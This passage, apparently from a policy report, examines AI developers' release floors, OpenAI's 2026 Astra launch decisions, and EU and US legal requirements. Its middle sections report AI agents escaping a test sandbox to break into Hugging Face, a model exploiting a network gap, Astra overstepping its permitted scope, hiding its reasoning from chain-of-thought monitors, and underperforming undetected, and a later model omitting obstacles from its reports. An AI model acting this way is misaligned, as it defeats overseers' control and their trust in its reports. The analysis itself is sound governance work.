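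This is close to a shared release floor, and the promise not to deploy has no exception for what a competitor does. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets a company continue because others would. A company could answer that it sets its own thresholds and that a threshold may allow for existing risk, and the text is loose enough to permit that argument. Compliance is also voluntary, and nobody has the power to decide whether a company has broken its promise.

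### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses the policies that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit. It uses 65 criteria based on risk management principles from other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the process.

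The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. Almost none of the companies set a quantitative limit on the risk they would tolerate, had a systematic way to look for unknown risks, or specified the capability level at which they would pause development.

The finding on pauses matters most for a release floor, because a company that hasn't said what would make it stop can continue without breaking its promise. OpenAI's instruction to halt at Critical is more specific than most, but OpenAI still decides when the halt ends.

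The percentages deserve less weight because they depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them. A framework that scores 30% isn't necessarily twice as safe as one that scores 15%. The study also assesses written policies rather than companies' behavior. A company could write an excellent policy and ignore it, or hold back a dangerous model without having promised to. The study came out before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so its findings describe an older set of promises.

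It is also getting harder to tell which document contains a company's promises, because Anthropic and OpenAI now have separate frameworks for new legal requirements. OpenAI's version, announced in May 2026, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as categories (OpenAI). Calvin objects that Anthropic's version is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules for internal use. A strict rule in one document may therefore not apply under the other.

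### Does one firm's floor help if its rivals have none?

Anthropic's rewrite and the exceptions for rivals are both based on the claim that a company achieves little by holding back when its competitors won't, but whether this is true depends on the danger.

It is most plausible for misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and a fifth of all attackers start with each. If one company adds perfect safeguards and nine in ten of the attackers it turns away go to a rival, it stops only 2% of all attackers. If the other four had already added the same safeguards, about 92% of attackers would end up at that company, and its safeguards would stop them all. The value of a company's safeguards therefore depends heavily on whether its rivals have them too, which is why companies want a common standard.

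Models are rarely equal, however. Amodei has said that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). While only one company's model has a dangerous ability, attackers can't get that ability from another model, so the company's safeguards have their full effect. A four-month lead also gives defenders four months to repair software or otherwise prepare. Anthropic's new condition reflects this, because a delay by the leader does the most good.

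Accidents are different because when a developer loses control of a model or lets someone steal its weights, the cause lies in that developer's own conduct. Suppose two companies each have a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one is about 4%. If one company's floor reduces its own chance to 0.2%, the total falls to 2.2%, even if the other company changes nothing. With ten companies at 2%, the same floor would reduce the total only from 18.3% to 16.8%, but the careful company would still have removed nine-tenths of the risk it was responsible for.

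A floor could do harm if a blocked launch sends users to a more dangerous product. Suppose a careful company's model lacks one safeguard and carries a 1% yearly risk, while a rival's model would carry 2% with the same users. If a share d of the careful company's users would switch, then holding the model back reduces risk only if

d × 2% < 1%

or if fewer than half of them would leave. If 80% left, the risk would rise from 1% to 1.6%.

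This is a good argument against leaving the market for years, but a much weaker one against a two-month delay, since most customers can keep using the company's previous model. The estimate of how many customers would leave also comes from people who want to launch.

### Whether good practice spreads

A floor may also reduce risk by changing what rivals do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and presents it as part of the case for having founded Anthropic. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that after a few of these conversations the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

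Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but there is better evidence for it. OpenAI's framework cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for two of its main documents, its capabilities and safeguards reports, and says a Meta framework helped inform its five criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they weren't simply carrying out what they agreed there. For companies that published later, it is hard to separate the influence of Anthropic's example from that of the promise they made in Seoul.

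A company that claims to raise standards by example should expect to influence others when it weakens its rules, too. Anthropic added its exception for when rivals are careless in October 2024, Google DeepMind's framework had one by February 2025, and OpenAI's followed in April. The dates don't prove that any company copied another, since all three faced the same competition.

### When every company has an exception

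An exception for rivals may be reasonable for one company but cause problems if every company has it. Under Anthropic's 2024 wording, a company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without them. Two companies with that rule could each cite the other's plans and launch without safeguards, even though neither would have done so first. OpenAI's rule mostly avoids this problem because it requires the company to confirm what has actually happened rather than rely on a rival's plans.

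Requiring each company not to meaningfully increase risk doesn't prevent small increases from adding up. Suppose one reckless release creates a 2% yearly risk, and ten other companies then relax their own safeguards. Each adds 0.2 percentage points and plausibly judges that this isn't a meaningful increase, but together they double the yearly risk to 4%.

A rule that requires a company to delay only if it has a significant lead also fails when two companies are level, because neither has to delay. That is probably also when both are under the most pressure to cut corners. In a close race, a delay by one company does little to stop misuse, which is the argument for the rule, but it would still prevent that company's own accidents.

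Companies sometimes slow down without a rule that clearly requires it. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to meet a higher standard of safety and security, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. These pauses suggest that restraint is possible despite competition, but they are not evidence that a floor exists, because the executives could have decided not to pause.

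If OpenAI often can't tell what safeguards its rivals use, as it has remarked, it will seldom be able to confirm rigorously that they are worse. The exception in section 4.3 would then be hard to use honestly, and OpenAI would lose little by giving it up. Amodei wants legislation, while OpenAI would prefer shared standards that let companies keep developing stronger models without penalising the more cautious ones. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce those standards.

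A developer could write different rules for different dangers. Security for model weights, containment during training and the ability to shut a model down mainly protect people from the developer's own mistakes, whatever its competitors have released. The developer could therefore require them without any exception for what rivals do. The argument from marginal risk applies mainly to safeguards against misuse, and only once an equally capable model without them is available. A developer could limit its exception to that case, have someone outside the company confirm it, and restore the safeguard if the rival adds one.

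## Did developers' release floors hold in 2026?

OpenAI made three disputed or difficult launch decisions in 2026. It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-6 Astra in September, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. None of these decisions involved a formal waiver. Following its safety rules took OpenAI weeks of work and delayed one model, but each time the company itself decided what the rules required, and no published requirement clearly stopped a launch that its executives wanted.

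### GPT-5.3-Codex: when does a safeguard apply?

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse and, before large-scale internal use, safeguards against a misaligned model. Critics, including a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction), and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not combine the two.

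OpenAI's distinction is sensible, because a misaligned model can do less damage if it can't stay on task for more than a few steps. But the framework lists the safeguards as a consequence of the High cyber rating, so the critics' reading is more natural. If OpenAI had always meant to require both conditions, it could have said so in the framework before the launch.

OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, one of the research categories for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations in 2025. A rule that failed closed would have required the safeguards until OpenAI had good evidence that the model lacked this ability.

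### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a developer can need protection from its own models before it releases them. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, which critics had worried about in February, was dangerous, because different agents were involved.

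OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. The agents in the original test were running without those safeguards. A floor that applied only on release day would not have helped. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* imposes a general duty to have sufficient safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at the Critical capability level.

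OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running code in its research clusters, or using tools that could reach the internet, until it had restored a more secure way to do so. It then decided case by case which work could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High.

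Some of the changes also affected releases. OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it couldn't solve its assigned problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also added monitoring for misaligned actions when customers use Astra, and a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it. The overview gives no pass mark for this evaluation, but a check that blocks internal use is much closer to a hard gate than an advisory review is.

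OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The problem may have been wider than one incident. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November, California's attorney general alleged that Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Those incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

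### GPT-6 Astra: training restarts before the rating

Astra was the first model to test the framework's instruction to halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified a standard for that level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and described its new controls |
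| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, described the safeguards that such a model needs, and judged Astra's sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical models when it restarted the run. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI listed stricter controls for Astra, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. The 18 August post added more detail about isolation and monitoring. Neither post set out what any Critical model would need before development could continue.

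OpenAI did that four days after the restart, and only in general terms. Its safeguards must prevent malicious users from developing attacks on well-protected systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI doesn't specify in the post how often a safeguard may fail.

The restart may still have complied with the framework, which requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it. OpenAI says the new safety and security requirements were in place before the run resumed. An internal document could have met the framework's requirements, but outsiders can't compare the restarted run with a standard they haven't seen.

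The order of events also meant the instruction to halt never clearly took effect. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so Astra was never officially both Critical and inadequately protected. The large run, meant for future versions of Astra, had resumed by then.

OpenAI started pausing work while the rating was still uncertain, which counts in its favour. A company trying to avoid its own rule could have kept everything running until it was sure. On 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra workloads had still not met the new security requirements, and OpenAI said the delays had been expensive.

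It is less clear how much of this restraint came from the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. But on 1 September OpenAI described the two-week training pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, to give it time to secure its training systems. If the incident was the main reason, the pause is weaker evidence that a written rule can stop a project before anything goes wrong.

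### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI released Astra after comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. In late September, news outlets reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested the same models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Which did better? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: refused cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% | Astra |
| OpenAI: tried to attack honeypot targets | 56% | 0% | Astra |
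| AISI: completed a forbidden attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% | Sol |

The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement but less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections besides the model's refusals, including software that detects harmful requests and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards were sufficient.

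The honeypot test gave Astra very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the systems around it instead. It never attempted an attack, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of trials. With no attacks in 100 independent trials, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

AISI's simulations involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes continued after AISI had explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some cases the model reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

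These findings don't directly contradict OpenAI's. AISI counted completed attacks, so its figure depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill, and Astra is much more skilled than Sol. A model that often tried to attack but failed would score well. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and said that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have influenced some of its behaviour. But Astra's greater skill hardly excuses its result, since a successful attack does more harm than a failed one.

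If Astra completes such attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol, as AISI's figures suggest, the other safeguards must cut the share they miss by a factor of 4.6 to keep the risk the same. OpenAI's tests gave reason to doubt that they would. The company monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

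OpenAI disclosed these results on the day of the release and argued that the model's better behaviour made up for them. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is useful evidence because the tasks resembled real use. But if some flags depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that writes less incriminating reasoning will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

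AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on AISI's alignment tests, so outside evidence was part of the release process. A release floor could have stated beforehand what would happen if outside testers found that a model ignored the limits of its task. The rule required only sufficient safeguards, so OpenAI could decide how much such a finding mattered.

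### GPT-6.1 Astra: a bar that nobody outside could see

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but announced at the end of September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

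The same change may have made GPT-6.1 both more useful and less safe, because an agent that works around every obstacle will sometimes bypass deliberate restrictions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up, but sometimes continued without the user's permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance.

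OpenAI had written down the subjects of the tests beforehand. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, has sections on obeying restrictions and not deceiving users. But no public document seems to give a score that GPT-6.1 had to reach on either. OpenAI may have had an internal pass mark, but the reported interviews don't mention one. Jain spoke of a trade-off, which sounds more like a judgement than a fixed limit.

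GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but the article doesn't name the evaluations. The bar for release can't sensibly have been "no worse than the last model on any test", because a workable rule has to specify how much worse is too much. If a new model were exactly as safe as the old one and took ten independent tests, it would score lower on about five of them by chance, and it would avoid a lower score on all ten less than once in a thousand tries.

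OpenAI's next release shows why the missing number matters. On 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This decline was in much the same area that had counted against GPT-6.1.

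The decline in GPT-6.2 may well have been smaller, or the model may have stayed within its scope much more reliably. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI hasn't published what made one model acceptable and the other not. The new models were also easier to jailbreak at first, and OpenAI adjusted which risky requests they refuse. thezvi was more alarmed that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He thinks OpenAI has no plan to fix this and that the monitoring will soon be of little use where it matters most.

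A written pass mark would also have to specify the version of the test. On 22 September, six days before the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the card's change log that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Retesting the old model keeps the comparison fair, but a limit set for an earlier version of a test might no longer be meaningful.

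OpenAI lost some time by holding GPT-6.1 back, though it plans to keep working on the underlying model. The news came a day before its annual developer conference, when the company had an obvious reason to have a new model ready. GPT-6.1 is the clearest case in 2026 of safety results stopping a launch, but it isn't clear that the people in charge had to act on those results.

### A safety review at every stage

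The safety reviews in OpenAI's account of 18 November are more systematic than these case-by-case decisions. They come before internal deployment and again before external deployment, and the main protections change as the model gains access to more of the outside world.

During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet trust the model, so it relies mostly on confinement and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees start using a model for practical work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on software that watches what it does. The same applies after release, when many more people can use the model.

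A model now has to pass one of these reviews before employees use it, which addresses a problem that the Hugging Face incident exposed. In a later failure, on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI responded by stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can stop further model output from research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

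The reviews amount to a floor only if one weak protection is enough to fail them. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the "combined protections" are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so a strong protection can make up for a weak one. But if staff rely on a model's written reasoning both to judge its alignment and to monitor its actions, a model that hides its reasoning weakens both the assessment and the monitoring. A hard gate could require a minimum level of monitorability regardless of the model's other results.

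It is also unclear who has to agree. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. A full review would be excessive for many small decisions during research, but "must" would be much better than "may" for a move to internal use or to customers. The September safety-case guidelines would let several senior reviewers veto a training run, but the November account doesn't clearly extend that power to releases.

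Outside evaluators may make the reviews easier to check. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire two days before it published this account. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The evaluators can usefully tell the public that a safeguard is weak, but publishing reports does not give them the power to stop a launch.

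### Ways around a floor that need no waiver

A waiver at least leaves a record that a system failed a requirement. A company can also release a system in ways that leave no such record, and some of those ways are proper.

| Route | Closest example from 2026 | A rule that would make it harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow reading | OpenAI required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex only if it also had long-range autonomy | In doubtful cases, apply the safeguard until someone independent decides |
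| Reclassification | OpenAI rated Astra Critical only after restarting the large run | Apply the stricter rules while the rating is uncertain |
| Limited or internal release | The agents in the July test ran without the safeguards that customers had | Apply the floor wherever the model could do the harm |
| Standard written after the fact | OpenAI described the safeguards for Critical models four days after the restart | Publish the standard before work resumes |
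| Amendment | OpenAI started rewriting its framework as Astra approached its highest threshold | Make changes take effect only after a delay |

The evidence for reclassification is the weakest. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lowered a model's rating to launch it, and it raised Astra's rating and applied stricter controls beforehand. The delay in making that rating official mattered only because the framework requires a halt at that rating. A clearer example is the traveller identity app that US Customs and Border Protection moved out of the high-impact category.

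A limited release can be a good safeguard against misuse. OpenAI initially gave Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, which made it harder for criminals to use them. But choosing users carefully doesn't protect against a model that exceeds its instructions. The agents in July were working for OpenAI's own researchers, who presumably didn't want to attack Hugging Face. A developer should therefore be able to relax its safeguards against misuse for a small trusted group, but should keep the ones that contain the model.

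Writing the standard afterwards is a problem even if everyone is honest, because the people writing it already know what the model can do and which safeguards are ready. They may sincerely conclude that those safeguards are the ones that matter. OpenAI used its unpublished bar for GPT-6.1 to reach a cautious decision, but that bar has the same weakness. Executives can set a lower bar for the next model, also without publishing it.

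OpenAI's rewrite of its framework is harder to judge because the company had not published the new version when it released Astra, so the rewrite didn't make that launch possible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the old framework dates to 2023. Rules that old probably needed changing, and OpenAI said it was making its safeguards tougher. The timing is still awkward because the people rewriting the rules could see which model the rules were about to restrict. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic had already changed its own promise to pause.

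The closest example of a floor that held was OpenAI's treatment of individual research workloads in August. The company set stricter security controls, stopped the Astra work that didn't meet them, and kept much of it stopped while engineers moved it to safer systems. A good score on another measure apparently didn't allow a workload that failed these controls to continue. These were requirements for research, though, and OpenAI's own staff judged whether each workload met them.

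There is much less evidence from other companies. Anthropic's training delay in November also concerned development, and the company has not cited a published requirement that forced it to wait. To show that a release floor had held, a developer would have to publish a pass mark, test a finished model that it wanted to launch, and withhold the model when it failed. OpenAI came close with GPT-6.1 and could supply what was missing by publishing its limits for scope violations and misreporting before it tests the next Astra.

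## Which floors does the law set, and who may waive them?

A company can change a release floor that it sets for itself. A legislature can take that power away, but few AI laws do so completely. Most require a company or agency to assess the risk, then let somebody decide that the risk is acceptable. To judge how firm a legal requirement is, it helps to ask what must be true before anyone uses the system, who may grant an exception, and who checks.

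| Law or policy | What must hold before use | Who may grant an exception | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | The system falls outside the bans | Nobody for most bans; a court or independent authority for some police uses | National authorities |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Design requirements and an acceptable residual risk | A national authority, for unfinished assessments only | Mostly the provider, then national authorities |
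| EU Code of Practice | The company judges its systemic risk acceptable | Nobody, but the company writes the criteria | The European Commission |
| US Memo 25-21 | Seven minimum practices for high-impact AI | The agency's Chief AI Officer | An internal reviewer and the White House budget office |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior review of certain autonomous weapons | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Senior defence officials |
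| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on the model | The company, by amending its framework | The state's attorney general |

### Bans in the EU's AI Act

The closest thing to a release floor in the European Union's AI Act is Article 5, which bans a short list of practices. For example, a company may not build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. No official has a general power to waive these bans for a particular product. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

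*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, notes that many of the bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, if their country's law allows it. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case the police can start at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the results.

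This is close to a waiver, except that legislators chose the acceptable reasons in advance and the police can't approve their own request. The hospital could use the same design for unforeseen emergencies by letting an outside safety officer approve an urgent repair and requiring the team to switch the agent off if the officer refuses.

Two more bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the bans, treats two kinds of product differently. If a developer intends a system to produce such material, safeguards can't make it legal to sell. Almost any capable image generator could produce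 it too, so the developer of a general one breaks the ban only if both of these are true:

- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require significant technical changes to the system.
- The developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Under an explanatory passage in the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. "Sufficiently" is as vague here as in OpenAI's framework, but a regulator can overrule the company's reading of it. The test also gets stricter as the industry's safeguards improve, without anyone amending the law.

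Developers can't avoid the bans in Article 5 by calling a launch a trial. The Act lets them test some high-risk systems in real conditions before the systems are ready for sale, but the bans still apply during the test.

### High-risk systems: who judges the residual risk?

The Act permits high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if they meet a list of requirements. Two of these resemble hard gates in the hospital's floor. The system must be able to log events automatically, and the people overseeing it must be able to halt it safely, for example with a stop button.

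Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this. In practice the provider does, and most standalone high-risk systems need no outside assessment before launch. Providers must test against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand, so they can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results, but they don't have to publish the thresholds.

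Under Article 46, the Act's formal exception for high-risk systems, a national authority can allow a particular system to launch before the provider completes the required assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life and health. For example, if a flood overwhelmed a region's emergency services, the authority could allow an otherwise ready system for sorting emergency calls to be used for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object.

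The authority may grant this emergency exception only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's design requirements. A call-sorting system that nobody could switch off would not qualify, even during a severe flood. This is a good way to write an emergency exception because it relaxes the procedure for proving safety but keeps the safety requirements in force. Its weakness is that an authority in a hurry would have to rely mostly on the provider's evidence.

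The European Union's 2026 regulation also lets the Commission limit a requirement of the Act for a whole class of products if it finds that existing product law protects people at least as well. Deciding this by class is safer than letting each launch team claim that its substitute is just as good.

### A deadline that moved six days before it arrived

As of the end of November 2026, none of these requirements for high-risk systems applied yet. The rules for standalone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

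This was an amendment that the EU had debated in public for months. There was also a fair reason for it, since the technical standards for compliance were late and many countries had not set up the bodies to assess it. A gate that nobody knows how to test for will mostly block systems wrongly and cause arguments. But people whom the requirements would have protected from August 2026 must now wait at least 16 months longer, and companies that prepared on time benefit less from having done so.

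The regulation also clarifies that once a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid redesigning afterwards, even if a new design would be safer. This concession matters less for AI than for machinery, because few developers can sell the same model for long.

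### The Code of Practice: acceptable by the company's own criteria

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and companies can comply with them by following the Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that signs the Code writes down its criteria for acceptable risk before a launch. These must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which its models haven't reached. To decide whether it may continue, the company then assesses the model, adds a safety margin, and judges each systemic risk separately and all of them together.

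The margin has to allow for abilities that appear after testing, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people might get around. Suppose a company sets its limit at 60% success on a set of hacking tasks, and a new model scores 45%. If better prompting has added up to 20 points to earlier models' scores, the company should treat this model as though it scored 65%, which is over the limit.

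If the risk is unacceptable, or may soon become so, the company must act, for example by restricting the model's use, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assess the risk again. It may go ahead only once the risk is acceptable. The Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises it, doesn't allow a chief executive to approve an unacceptable risk, so it is stricter on this point than OpenAI's framework.

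The company still chooses the criteria and can revise them if it documents the reasons. The Commission's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework and a report on each model before release, but the company doesn't need the Office's approval to launch. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. A recall can end the risk from a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not from one whose weights are already public.

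### US agencies: 445 high-impact uses and hardly any waivers

In 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued Memo 25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It lets a Chief AI Officer waive one of its minimum practices to reduce overall risk or protect critical operations. The officer must reassess the waiver if conditions change significantly and can revoke it at any time.

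OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. If an agency waives requirements for an AI use it keeps secret, it must still include that use in a public count of uses with waivers and state how many requirements it waived for each.

Government Executive (2026) reports that agencies listed 445 high-impact uses. In April, FedScoop found that most agencies' entries didn't mention waivers, and called the Department of Energy "one of the only agencies" with a waiver in use. The waiver excused a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons from past work, and the department had rated it as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver. There seems to be no published total of waivers across the government.

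Agencies have easier ways to avoid the requirements than a waiver, chiefly by rating a use as not high-impact, so a low number of waivers may not mean that most agencies comply. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent reconstruction of the government's data, counts 110 uses that agencies determined were not high-impact even though they fall into a category presumed to be. Many of these decisions may be correct, because the categories are broad. An official has to document the decision for the Chief AI Officer, and the agency has to publish a summary with its justification, but OMB receives the full document only if it asks. A waiver also has to be justified to OMB and certified again every year, and these stricter conditions may encourage agencies to change the rating instead.

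Agencies also rate their systems very differently. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services rated two of its nearly 450 AI uses high impact, compared with 23% of uses at Homeland Security and 59% at Veterans Affairs. At Homeland Security's rate, the health department would have about 100 high-impact uses. This doesn't show that the department misclassified anything, since much of its AI may be office software. But the uses it had marked for extra scrutiny a year earlier are no longer rated high impact, including one that analyses data about the parents or guardians of separated migrant children.

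An August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, may take more systems out of the high-impact group. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the memo treats AI that supports the evaluation of applicants as probably not high-impact. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* adds the condition that an official must independently review the applicant's record. If the official merely ratifies the AI's output, the use is high-impact. The distinction is reasonable, but an agency would have trouble proving whether a busy official had reviewed the record or merely ratified the output, just as the hospital can't tell from a click whether a clinician read the order.

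An agency can also decide that a practice doesn't apply. Memo 25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate" and a fail-safe only when practicable. Homeland Security rated an airport screening tool high-impact but marked the appeal process "not applicable", according to FedScoop. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. The department also moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot" status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices, although it had been operating since September 2025.

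The department's new power to waive its own AI bans comes with fewer conditions than Memo 25-21 sets for waiving minimum practices. Bowman told Wilkinson that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. If the department waived one of the memo's practices, the memo's reporting rules should still apply, because waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy. But those rules don't cover the department's own bans. The department could therefore waive a ban on mass surveillance more easily than a requirement to train staff.

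### Autonomous weapons and urgent need

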